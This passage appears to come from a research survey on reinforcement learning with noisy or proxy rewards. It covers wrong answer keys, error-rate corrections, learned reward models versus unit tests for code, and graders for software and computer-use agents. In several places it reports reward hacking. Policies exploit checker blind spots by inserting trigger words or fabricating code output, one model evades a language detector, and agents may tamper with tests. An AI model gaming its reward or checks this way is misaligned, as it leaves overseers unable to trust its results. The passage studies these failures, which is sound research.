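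Chen and colleagues propose instead that random rewards harm stronger models less. If n of G answers are correct, a clean checker would give the correct answers a combined reward of n(G−n)/G above the group average. They prove that random rewards lose exactly this amount on average. For 16 answers, the loss is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when fourteen are. This helps explain why strong models train more steadily, but not why accuracy goes up, because the average loss equals the entire signal that a clean checker would have provided.

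Another explanation is that the models had seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?*, a 2025 reply to the spurious-reward results, tested random and inverted rewards on Qwen and Llama models. According to Gupta and Joshi, its main evidence is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains. Chen and colleagues reply that a smaller Qwen model, which may have seen the same problems, did not gain as much. But they also say that the base and the teacher of their Llama model both show signs of exposure to MATH-500, so its gain does not rule out memorization.

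The mechanism is still unsettled, but there is less disagreement about what the gains mean. Shao and colleagues state in the February 2026 revision of their abstract that large gains on Qwen models need not reflect real improvements in capability. Gupta and Joshi conclude that a model's existing habits can outweigh the reward, and that almost any reward can look useful on a benchmark older than the model. These problems affect much of the evidence on proxy rewards, since 44 of the 46 policy-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model. A gain on MATH-500 is weak evidence for a proxy unless it clearly exceeds the gain from random rewards and also appears in another model family.

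### Wrong answer keys

The run meant to reward wrong answers also rewarded some correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of the supposedly incorrect labels and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had not recognized an equivalent expression. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker and manual inspection to remove 16.4% of the dataset, leaving 12,769 problems with wrong labels.

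They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned set. Training on its wrong labels gave lower accuracy than training on correct labels, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another competition. It did no better than rewarding any boxed answer. As the share of wrong labels rose from 10% to 100%, the average drop in accuracy grew from 1.5 to 9.8 points. The model trained only on wrong labels also solved fewer problems than the model before this training when both had several attempts.

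A wrong label taken from the model's own mistakes is worse than a randomly flipped reward. Every time the problem comes up, it penalizes the correct answer and rewards a mistake the model already tends to make. In Zhu and Kang's runs, the average training reward was 149% higher with wrong labels than with correct ones, because the model could easily repeat its own mistakes.

They also tried random integers as the answer key, which left accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. Unlike Shao and colleagues' coin flips, a random key gives most groups no match and therefore no signal. When one of 16 answers does match by chance, GRPO gives it an advantage of +3.87, which may be why these rare matches did so much damage.

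*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) distinguishes "active" wrong labels, which the policy can produce and training can therefore reinforce, from "inactive" ones, which the policy cannot produce. *DE-Venus* (2026) used Qwen3-4B-Base to test a method that corrects labels during training. When half the labels were wrong but inactive, the method recovered 8.8 points on tests similar to the training data. When 90% of the labels were wrong and active, accuracy fell sharply and the method recovered only a little.

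Other experiments found that models tolerated more corruption. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct labels with the model's most common wrong answer and found that most results stayed close to those from clean training with up to 30% wrong labels. Qwen tolerated up to 70% in mathematics and science, but both Qwen and Llama did worse at 50% on graph problems. Llama's training reward on mathematics was nearly the same at every error rate, which suggests that it was memorizing the labels. Gupta and Joshi also describe work by Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) that reversed the rewards for 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% for clean training, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed.

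These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Random reversals still leave correct answers favored on average, while labels taken from the model's mistakes consistently favor wrong answers on the affected problems. Some of the disagreement is also about what counts as a small loss, since a drop of 1.5 points at a 10% error rate could be described as either tolerance of noise or damage from it.

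Zhu and Kang found similar harm from ordinary human mistakes. They took 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. They then compared training on the original examples with training on corrected ones, using five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters. Training on the originals lowered accuracy on a corrected test set by 5.7 to 12.1 points.

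### Correcting for known error rates

If a checker's errors are random and their rates are known, a trainer can compensate for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose two ways to do this in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. Their backward correction uses both error rates to recover the clean reward on average. In its basic form, it replaces the noisy reward r with

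$$\hat r = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}}$$

With a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 10%, the corrected reward is 1.14 for an accepted answer and −0.29 for a rejected one. Correct answers then average 1 and wrong answers average 0, as they would with a perfect checker. The correction divides by one minus the sum of the two error rates, so it magnifies the noise in individual rewards as that sum approaches 1. GRPO's normalization would cancel this rescaling, so the trainer has to apply the correction after normalizing.

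The forward correction needs only the false negative rate. According to Gupta and Joshi, the trainer can estimate this rate by having a small language model recheck about 10% of rejected answers. In a test where the checker wrongly rejected certain answer formats, the correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, the gain over the plain rule-based reward was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. *Noise-Corrected GRPO* (2025), a related method, gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics when the rewards came from reward models.

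Both of Cai and colleagues' corrections assume that errors depend only on whether an answer is right. Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on wrong answer keys, where this assumption fails. Even with the true average error rate, which doesn't identify the wrong labels, the correction did not consistently improve on ordinary GRPO at 50% noise. Four other changes to the training algorithm did not help much either, and all five methods finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below clean training.

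### Errors that the policy can find

Random noise experiments show how well training tolerates scattered errors. Plesner and colleagues themselves note that such experiments cannot show whether training would tolerate a persistent blind spot in the checker. To study that, researchers have to build a blind spot into the checker.

Egashira and colleagues corrupted the checker for arithmetic problems such as adding and subtracting several decimal numbers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, which began with about 20% of answers correct and reached about 90% with a clean checker. In one version, the checker accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy learned to open with it and still mostly reasoned correctly, but accuracy leveled off early. When the word was "python", the policy learned to write code and make up the code's output, and accuracy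 collapsed. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies as 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for clean training.

Whether training collapses or plateaus depends on what else the policy does when it uses the trigger phrase. Egashira and colleagues measured the average advantage that a clean checker would give to answers containing the phrase. Training collapsed when the phrase was common and tended to appear in wrong answers, and it plateaued when the phrase tended to appear in correct ones. Rare phrases that appeared mostly in wrong answers usually died out before the policy could exploit them.

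Another version of the checker accepted answers close to the correct number. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and learning stalled. The researchers then halved the accepted range by allowing errors on only one side of the correct number. The one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at the start but produced a worse policy, probably because it pushed the answers steadily in one direction.

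Wrongly rejecting correct answers did less harm, even when almost all of them were rejected. One checker rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to evade the language detector by repeating words, after which both could improve at arithmetic. But if a checker rejected every answer in one subject, the policy would have no way around it and could learn nothing in that subject.

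Occasionally using the clean checker helped, though the size of the effect depended on the blind spot. Using it on every tenth step mostly removed the plateaus, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the policy kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then accepted everything and provided no signal, so the policy learned almost entirely from the steps that used the clean checker.

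## Reward models in place of unit tests on programming problems

Programming allows a direct comparison between a proxy reward and a verifiable one. Researchers can train one policy with unit tests and another with a reward model, then grade both by running their programs on separate benchmarks. The errors in this comparison come from real reward models, and nobody knows their form in advance, whereas researchers chose the errors in the corruption experiments.

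### AceCoder: a reward model that mostly trailed the tests

*ACECODER* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) derived both the reward model and the unit-test reward from the same tests. GPT-4o-mini rewrote existing programming questions and wrote about 20 tests for each. A stronger coding model then wrote a program for each question, and the researchers dropped every test that this program failed. They also dropped questions with fewer than five remaining tests, which left 87,149 questions with about 16 tests each.

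The reward model, AceCodeRM, was trained on about 300,000 pairs of programs, formed from 16 samples per question from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The preferred program in a pair had to pass more than 80% of the tests, and its pass rate had to be more than 40 percentage points higher than the other's. Three policies were then trained on the harder questions with each of two rewards, AceCodeRM's score and a test-based reward that was 1 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise. The table gives averages over nine benchmark scores.

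| Starting policy | Before training | Trained on reward model | Trained on tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.6 | 51.5 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | 44.4 | 49.1 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2 | 55.3 | 55.9 |

Each result comes from one training run, and two of the three gaps between the two rewards are under a point. The base model is the most informative case because it improved the most. It gained 7.9 points when trained with the tests and 4.7 with the reward model, about 60% as much.

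That average combines very different results. On HumanEval, which asks for short functions, training raised the base model's score from 61.6% to 83.5% with the reward model and to 84.1% with the tests. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems, the score fell from 28.7% to 25.7% with the reward model but was nearly unchanged at 28.5% with the tests. Training with the reward model also lowered three of the model's four scores on BigCodeBench, whose tasks rely on many software libraries.

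Zeng and colleagues say reward hacking may have caused the worse results, but they don't show the reward rising while accuracy fell. A reward model that was simply inaccurate on these harder tasks could have caused them too.

### How CodeScaler scores a program

In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) retrained SkyworkRM, a general-purpose reward model with 8 billion parameters, on programs from an ordinary test-based training run. In that run, they trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO for 250 steps on DeepCoder, a set of 24,000 programming problems. DeepCoder's curators kept only problems that had at least five tests and an official solution that passed them all.

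The researchers saved the eight programs that the policy wrote for each problem and discarded those from the first 100 steps. They paired programs that passed every test with programs that failed at least one, which gave 52,574 pairs. Programs written partway through training vary widely in quality and resemble those that the reward model will later score.

About 30% of the data consisted of extra pairs in which the losing program solved a different problem. Without these pairs, a policy might earn high scores with tidy code unrelated to the problem. Adding these pairs raised the AUC, the chance that a correct program outscores an incorrect one, from 0.911 to 0.990 on a held-out set that included mismatched programs.

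During training, a response receives a reward of 0 unless it contains exactly one code block and the code parses as valid Python. Broken code fails unit tests automatically, but a reward model may score it highly because it looks plausible.

A reward of 0 is not automatically the lowest, however. Bradley-Terry training determines only the differences between scores, so a valid program's score can be negative. At the start of one run, 32.2% of rollouts had negative scores. Zhu and colleagues therefore transform the raw score z of each valid program with

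$$f(z) = \ln(1 + e^z)$$

This function is always positive. It is nearly equal to z for large scores and close to zero for very negative ones. The table shows its effect on a group of four programs with invented scores.

| Program | Raw score | Advantage from raw scores | Transformed score | Advantage from transformed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | +1.61 | 8.00 | +1.73 |
| B | −2 | −0.47 | 0.13 | −0.55 |
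| C | −5 | −1.09 | 0.01 | −0.59 |
| Broken code | 0 (fixed) | −0.05 | 0 (fixed) | −0.59 |

With raw scores, the broken program would rank second and training would barely discourage it. The transformation moves it to last place but also nearly erases the difference between B and C. In the actual runs, the share of invalid responses fell from 30–37% to about 7% for the 8B policy and 1.3% for a 14B policy by step 250.

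### CodeScaler compared with tests

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base on three sets of problems. DeepCoder has curated tests, while language models wrote the tests for KodCode and rStarCoder. They graded the trained models by running their programs on MBPP's basic problems and on three sets of contest problems: LiveCodeBench, CodeContests and Codeforces. Each score below is the percentage of correct programs over eight attempts per problem, averaged over the four benchmarks.

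| Training problems | Reward | 8B policy | 14B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.96 | 31.79 |
| DeepCoder | Tests | 37.01 | 39.12 |
| DeepCoder | SkyworkRM | 29.33 | 35.08 |
| DeepCoder | AceCodeRM | 33.19 | 38.17 |
| DeepCoder | CodeScaler | 38.56 | 43.35 |
| KodCode | Tests | 33.54 | 37.73 |
| KodCode | CodeScaler | 35.26 | 39.44 |
| rStarCoder | Tests | 35.43 | 38.42 |
| rStarCoder | CodeScaler | 36.07 | 40.60 |

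Training with CodeScaler gave better results than training with the tests in all six comparisons, by 0.64 to 4.23 points, and on 21 of the 24 individual benchmark scores. The two older reward models gave worse results than the tests for both policies. With the 8B policy, SkyworkRM produced 36% of the improvement that the tests did, and AceCodeRM produced 68%.

These results are good evidence that CodeScaler can match unit tests, but weaker evidence that it is better. The paper reports one figure per setting and does not estimate how much results would vary across repeated training runs. In Plesner and colleagues' repeated runs, the uncertainty was often two or three points, although their validation set was smaller. The six comparisons are also not independent, because they share a reward model and two policies from one model family.

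The 4.23-point lead is harder to explain by chance, but more than a third of it comes from MBPP. Even AceCodeRM beat the tests by 5.8 points on that benchmark, so the test-based run may have done unusually badly there. The training settings also include a small KL penalty, which the researchers found helped stabilize training on a reward model. Some recent training recipes omit this penalty, so the settings may not have been ideal for training on the tests.

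Zhu and colleagues attribute the reward model's advantage over the kind of reward it learned from to its denser signal, since it still gives programs different scores when all eight fail the tests.

Density alone is probably not enough. The share of tests passed is also a denser reward than pass/fail, but it did not reliably improve the final policies. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two rewards in controlled experiments with several base models and training algorithms, and found that pass-rate updates did not consistently make fully correct programs more likely. This is plausible because a program can pass most tests with a method that would need replacing to pass them all.

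If CodeScaler's advantage is real, its scores must capture something the pass rate misses, such as whether a failing program uses a sound approach. CodeScaler may also penalize wrong programs that incomplete tests accept. In one rStarCoder problem, inputs can go up to 30 but the tests stop at 9, so a program that is far too slow for larger inputs still passes. Weak tests could explain some of CodeScaler's lead on the two synthetic datasets, but are less likely to explain its lead on DeepCoder.

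### What made the difference

Zhu and colleagues added the syntax checks and the score transformation to the original SkyworkRM to separate their effect from that of the retraining. On DeepCoder, this raised the 8B policy's average by 2.7 points, from 29.3 to 32.0. Replacing SkyworkRM with CodeScaler, the retrained model, raised it by another 6.6 points, to 38.6. The experiment did not include a CodeScaler run without the checks, so it is unclear whether CodeScaler needs them.

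The quality of the tests used to create the training pairs also mattered. The researchers built a second reward model from a run on KodCode, whose tests were written by a model, and used both reward models to train the 8B policy on rStarCoder. The table also shows the results of training on rStarCoder's own tests.

| Reward on rStarCoder | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
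| rStarCoder's own tests | 23.30 | 29.44 | 13.19 |
| Reward model built from KodCode | 23.79 | 28.19 | 11.58 |
| Reward model built from DeepCoder | 24.50 | 30.75 | 15.95 |

The reward model built from KodCode averaged 21.2 on these three benchmarks and the one built from DeepCoder averaged 23.7, compared with 22.0 for rStarCoder's own tests. In this comparison, the reward model outperformed those tests only when it was trained on curated tests.

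The evidence for strict pass/fail labels is weaker. Zhu and colleagues trained another version of CodeScaler that treated a program as correct if it passed more than 70% of its tests. The 8B policy's average fell from 38.56 to 37.94, and they attribute the drop to wrong programs among the positive examples. But the looser labels lowered the score substantially only on MBPP, from 75.90 to 71.09, and raised the average on the three contest benchmarks by 0.8 points. Loose labels therefore probably explain little of the 5.4-point gap between AceCodeRM and CodeScaler. AceCodeRM also learned from model-written tests and from another model's programs, and its runs may have lacked the syntax checks.

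Larger reward models produced better policies. The 8B policy scored 35.40 when trained with the 1.7B version of CodeScaler and 37.20 with the 4B version, about the same as when trained with unit tests. Plesner and colleagues found a similar effect of size in their graders, which were prompted models without this specialized training. The 1.7B CodeScaler trained a better policy than SkyworkRM even though it was worse at best-of-N selection. *SWE-RM*, a study of software engineering agents, describes a similar mismatch between how well a reward model selects answers and how well it works in training.

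### More problems and longer training

A reward model can score programs for problems that have no tests. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o write 20,000 new problems, added them to DeepCoder's 24,000, and trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the combined set.

| Reward | DeepCoder only | With 20,000 added problems |
|---|---|---|
| SkyworkRM | 29.33 | 30.98 (best checkpoint before collapse) |
| AceCodeRM | 33.19 | 32.43 |
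| CodeScaler | 38.56 | 39.60 |

With CodeScaler, the added problems raised the average by about one point. The paper's headline gain of 14.64 points is over the untrained model, and training on DeepCoder's tests alone gives a gain of 12.05 points. The new problems had no tests, so a test-based run on the full set was not possible.

Training with SkyworkRM collapsed, with responses becoming extremely long and reward scores dropping quickly. Because the reward fell too, unlike in ordinary reward hacking, a developer could have noticed the problem without any tests. With AceCodeRM, performance declined steadily throughout training. This could be due to reward hacking, or the reward model may have scored the new problems inaccurately.

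To check for reward hacking with CodeScaler, the researchers extended the 8B policy's run on DeepCoder from 250 to 650 steps and graded its programs by execution every 50 steps. Both the reward model's score and the share of correct programs rose steadily. This is fairly strong evidence against hacking over that period, though correctness could still decline with further training.

CodeScaler has biases that a policy could exploit. Among saved programs with known test results, Zhu and colleagues found 347 groups in which the top-scoring program was wrong. These programs were 28% longer than correct top-scoring ones, contained 37% more algorithm-related keywords and came with 38% longer reasoning. In another 166 groups, the lowest-scoring program was correct. Those responses were about half as long as incorrect low-scoring ones.

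One problem was to find the fewest swaps needed to move all black balls to the right and all white balls to the left. The reward model gave 3.97 to a correct program of 278 characters and 7.53 to a wrong program of 661 characters, which moved the balls in the opposite directions. If all the programs in a group are correct, unit tests give them the same reward, regardless of style. A reward model still ranks them, so training could favor longer programs that are no more correct.

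### Does this remove the need for tests?

CodeScaler moves the use of tests to an earlier stage. Building its reward model still required 24,000 problems with reliable tests and a completed test-based training run. A developer training only on those problems would save no work on test creation. The full process also uses more computation than the test-based run alone, because it adds reward model training and a second policy run.

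A reward model saves work when it is reused on other problems. Scoring programs with it can also be faster than running them on tests. In a best-of-N selection experiment on 467 Codeforces problems, the reward model took 146 seconds in total to score eight programs per problem, while running eight tests on each program took 517 seconds. Writing those tests with a language model took another 979 seconds.

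The DeepCoder comparison does not test this kind of reuse well, because CodeScaler was trained on test results from the same problems. KodCode and rStarCoder provide new problems, but there CodeScaler is compared with model-written tests, which gives it an advantage because it was built using curated tests. To find out what a developer loses by not writing careful tests for new problems, researchers would need to compare CodeScaler with curated tests on problems absent from its training data.

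Another option is to have a model write the tests. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used tests written by a 4B model as the reward for training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with gains comparable to those from ground-truth tests. This approach still checks programs by running them, but the expected outputs the model writes may be wrong.

### CodeRM-NT: training labels without unit tests

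*CodeRM-NT* (Xia, Zhang and Sun, 2026) removed unit tests from the reward model's training as well. The researchers generated code with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores several ways of continuing a partial solution and spends more effort on the promising ones. Language models guided the search, and a judge assessed execution traces, which are step-by-step records of what a program does. The researchers then used the resulting scores as labels to train the reward model.

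This relies less on tests than CodeScaler does, but makes the reward model dependent on the judge. If the judge regularly accepts a certain kind of wrong program, the reward model can learn the same mistake. Curated tests can also be incomplete, but they at least compare a program's actual output with an expected one.

In the model card for *CodeRM-NT*, Rishubi gives results for five policies trained with either the reward model or synthetic unit tests. The scores are averages over six benchmark results.

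| Policy | Synthetic tests | CodeRM-NT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 47.4 | 48.4 | +1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 56.2 | 56.8 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 62.1 | 62.2 | +0.1 |
| GLM-4-9B | 57.5 | 58.3 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 72.1 | 72.7 | +0.6 |

CodeRM-NT has the higher average for every policy, including one outside the Qwen family, but the differences are small. Of the 30 individual benchmark scores, CodeRM-NT is ahead on 19, tied on 3 and behind on 8. The model card has no scores for the untrained policies, so the near ties could partly reflect runs in which neither reward improved the policy much.

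The comparison also uses only synthetic tests, which can be a weak baseline. In the CodeScaler experiments, the 8B policy scored 3.5 points higher on average when trained on DeepCoder with its curated tests than when trained on KodCode with its synthetic ones. Some of that gap may come from differences between the two sets of problems, and the benchmarks differ from those used for CodeRM-NT. Still, CodeRM-NT led synthetic tests by about 0.6 points, so it might trail curated ones.

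## Judging whole runs by software and computer-use agents

A software agent is a language model that works inside a code repository. Given an issue (a bug report or feature request), it searches and edits files and runs commands over many steps, then submits a patch (a set of code changes). A computer-use agent works through a graphical interface by clicking and typing. In both cases, the rewarded rollout is the whole run, so a verifiable reward takes more time and computation to obtain and is less informative than it is for a short program.

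### What changes when the rollout is a long run

To test a patch, the trainer needs a container, an isolated copy of the repository with its dependencies installed. Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *SWE-World* that many repositories do not build reliably in containers, and that storing and distributing large numbers of container images is a heavy burden for academic groups. Similarly, Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) found in *Darwin Mobile Agent* that interacting with phones, rather than running the model, was the main bottleneck in training, and that completely resetting a device takes several minutes.

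The reward is also sparser. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that runs by computer-use agents last 50 to 200 steps and typically receive a single pass/fail reward at the end. With such a reward, a coding agent that almost repairs the faulty function gets the same zero as one that never opens the right file.

The tests are also less reliable. Training sets for software agents often reuse tests from GitHub repositories, which developers wrote to check their own fixes. *SWE-RM* reports that such tests are often too specific and sometimes have nothing to do with the issue, so they can reject a correct patch. An agent that can edit files may tamper with the tests.

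A model grader doesn't need to run the tests, but it has to process the whole run, including every file the agent opened and every error message it received. In SWE-RM's data, a grader with a limit of 32,000 tokens could score only 12.5% of runs. A limit of 128,000 covered 99.5%, and 256,000 covered all. When the grader chose the best of 32 runs for each issue, raising its limit from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens increased the share of issues solved from 67.4% to 74.4%.

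### How SWE-RM scores a run

*SWE-RM*, a December 2025 study by researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba's Qwen team, trained a reward model with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. The prompt contains the log of the run and the final patch, and asks whether the assistant resolved the request. The score comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to the two possible answers:

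$$s = \frac{P(\text{YES})}{P(\text{YES}) + P(\text{NO})}$$

If the model gives YES a probability of 0.60 and NO a probability of 0.20, the score is 0.75. The model writes no reasoning first, so scoring takes a single output token.

To train SWE-RM, the researchers collected more than 400,000 runs from several agents, kept about 100,000 usable ones, and labeled each by whether its patch passed unit tests. They also dropped issues that no run had solved, since overly strict tests often cause this. SWE-RM therefore still depends on tests, as CodeScaler does.

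### Two graders with the same best-of-N gain

Early in the project, the researchers compared two graders that performed similarly in best-of-N selection, where grader A raised the share of issues solved by 4.7 points and grader B by 4.5. When they used the graders as rewards, the policy trained on A improved smoothly, while training on B became unstable and collapsed.

Best-of-N selection depends only on which run gets the highest score, but training uses the scores of all the runs. The graders did differ on two other measures. A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's, so A gave the solved run the higher score in about 10 more of every 100 pairs of one solved and one unsolved run. B's calibration error was about three times as large as A's. To calculate this error, the researchers sorted scores into ten bands and compared the average score in each band with the share of its runs that had solved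 the issue. If runs with scores around 0.9 succeed 60% of the time, that band has an error of 0.3.

This comparison shows that best-of-N gains are not enough to choose a reward model, but it doesn't show which of the other two measures matters, because the graders differed in both. They also differed in training data. Each learned from 20,000 runs, but A's data came from several agents and sources and had two successes for every failure, while B's came from one source and had four failures for every success. The AUC also pools runs on all 500 test issues, so a grader can raise it by recognizing easy issues, even though training compares only runs on the same issue.

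The theoretical argument for calibration is also weak. According to the paper's appendix, a perfectly calibrated score leaves the expected update unbiased. But calibration helps only if the scores also separate good runs from bad ones. A grader that gave every run the policy's average success rate would be perfectly calibrated but provide no training signal.

### Four rewards compared

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, which had already had supervised fine-tuning on agent runs, with a variant of GRPO and 16 runs per issue. They compared four rewards: test results, the SWE-RM score, the sum of the two, and the score of a poorly calibrated reward model with a similar best-of-N gain. They then used real tests to grade one attempt at each issue in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked issues.

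Training on tests alone gave a success rate of 51.8%, and training on tests plus the model score gave 54.8%. With the model score alone, the policy improved faster at first than with tests but made less progress later. The table shows success rates on four other benchmarks.

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests plus model score | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
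| Model score alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated model score | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The model score alone was about as good a reward as the tests, averaging 25.9% compared with 25.5%. This result bears on whether a proxy can replace a verifiable reward. The paper's abstract credits SWE-RM with a 3-point gain on SWE-bench Verified, but that gain came from using both rewards together.

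That gain is 15 of 500 issues, and the paper does not report repeated training runs. However, the combined reward scored highest on all five benchmarks, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

The policy trained with the poorly calibrated reward model averaged only 14.5% across the four benchmarks. That reward model was trained on 5,000 runs, a twentieth of SWE-RM's data, and had a lower AUC, so poor calibration may not be the main cause of the low score. The results don't include the starting policy's score, so they don't show whether this reward made the policy worse or just failed to improve it.

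### How the combined reward orders runs

The combined reward adds the model score s, which lies between 0 and 1, to a base value that depends on the outcome:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + s & \text{if the patch resolves the issue} \\ -0.5 + s & \text{if the run is unfinished} \\ s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A run that resolves the issue earns between 1 and 2, one that finishes but fails earns between 0 and 1, and one that doesn't finish earns between −0.5 and 0.5. A run that passes the tests therefore scores at least as high as one that doesn't. The model score mainly ranks runs with the same test result, although it can also place an unfinished run above a finished one that failed.

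This ordering does not guarantee that training reinforces every passing run. Suppose three of four runs pass, but the model gives one of them a very low score:

| Run | Tests | Model score | Combined reward | Advantage from tests alone | Advantage from combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | 0.9 | 1.9 | +0.58 | +1.06 |
| B | Pass | 0.8 | 1.8 | +0.58 | +0.86 |
| C | Pass | 0.1 | 1.1 | +0.58 | −0.55 |
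| D | Fail | 0.7 | 0.7 | −1.73 | −1.36 |

Run C still ranks above run D, but it falls below the group's average, so training makes it less likely. This is useful if C's patch is bad and passed only because the tests were weak, but harmful if the patch is good and the model scored it too low.

When every run in a group fails, nearly all the differences in reward come from the model score. This can speed up learning, but the tests don't protect against reward hacking in these groups. The penalty for unfinished runs may also explain part of the improvement, since the paper describes the tests-only reward as a plain 0 or 1.

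*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a more cautious combination. Passing runs all earn 1, and failed runs earn between −0.15 and +0.15, so a passing run can never fall below the group's average. The policy acts as the judge, comparing pairs of failed runs on the same issue using summaries that leave out the agent's reasoning. For this step it is also given the correct patch, which it does not have while working on the issue. It judges which run made more progress and how clear the difference is, and a Bradley-Terry fit turns these comparisons into scores.

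Wu and colleagues compared this reward with tests alone, using two Qwen3 models. The table gives average success rates over three evaluations.

| Policy and training steps | SWE-bench Verified, tests alone | SWE-bench Verified, combined | SWE-bench-Live Lite, tests alone | SWE-bench-Live Lite, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, 270 steps | 31.0 | 33.2 | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| 14B, 400 steps | 32.1 | 34.7 | 6.3 | 8.1 |
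| 32B, 270 steps | 34.4 | 35.5 | 7.7 | 8.6 |

The combined reward did better in all six comparisons, by 0.9 to 2.6 points. The reported standard deviations, up to 1.7 points, come from repeated evaluations of one trained model, not from repeated training. A control run provides stronger evidence. When the 14B policy received random bonuses of the same size, it solved 30.9% of issues, no more than with tests alone, so the benefit depended on the content of the judge's rankings. Ranking only the passing runs raised the success rate to 32.0%, and also ranking the failing runs raised it to 33.1%, so most of the benefit came from ranking the failures.

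Other researchers have combined the two kinds of reward in similar ways. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) rescales reward-model scores separately for the answers a verifier accepts and those it rejects. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a grader with a human-written rubric to choose runs for fine-tuning a software agent. The agent passed more tests than one fine-tuned on runs chosen by test results alone.

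### Rewards that avoid running the code

In an earlier approach, *SWE-RL* (2025), Wei, Duchenne and colleagues rewarded a patch for its textual similarity to the developers' fix. This takes little compute and requires no tests or learned grader, but it can give a low reward to a correct patch that looks quite different from that fix and a high reward to a nearly identical patch that contains a fatal mistake.

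SWE-World replaces the container with language models. One model predicts the output of the agent's commands, and another predicts the unit test results, writing a test report before giving a reward of 0 or 1. Both have access to the correct patch. After supervised fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 52.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, and reinforcement learning in the simulated environment raised this to 55.0%. The gain shows that simulated test results can improve a policy, but it is measured against the fine-tuned model, so it does not show how the simulated reward compares with real tests.

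*PIPer* (Kovrigin, Eliseeva and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to environment setup, where the model writes a script that installs everything a repository needs. The researchers had GPT-4.1 predict whether each script would crash and how many imports would still be broken afterward, instead of running the script in a container and counting broken imports with Pyright, a code analysis tool. An empty script earns −1, a script that GPT-4.1 expects to crash earns 0, and any other script earns 1 minus 0.01 for each predicted broken import, with a minimum of 0. If GPT-4.1 correctly predicts 12 broken imports, the script earns 0.88, although the benchmark counts it as a failure.

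The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 228 repositories from EnvBench, a benchmark for this task, and kept 96 for validation. They graded the final models by running the scripts. The table shows the average number of repositories each model set up correctly.

| Training | All 329 repositories | 96 validation repositories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Judge reward only | 11.8 | 3.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 13.0 | 3.2 |
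| Fine-tuning, then judge reward | 19 | 5.2 |

Training on the judge reward clearly improved the model, since it produced more working scripts both with and without fine-tuning. The fine-tuning stage did use execution, because its examples were scripts from a larger model that had run without crashing. But Kovrigin and colleagues did not train a policy on the executable reward, and they expect real feedback to work better.

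### Graders for computer-use agents

Screenshots may not show whether a computer-use agent completed its task. For example, a document can look correct on screen even though the agent never saved it. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a grader that can inspect the computer's final state. A judge model lists the conditions for success, then uses the agent's actions and latest screenshots to mark each condition as met, violated or unresolved. If any are unresolved, a second model opens menus and files to look for evidence, in up to two rounds.

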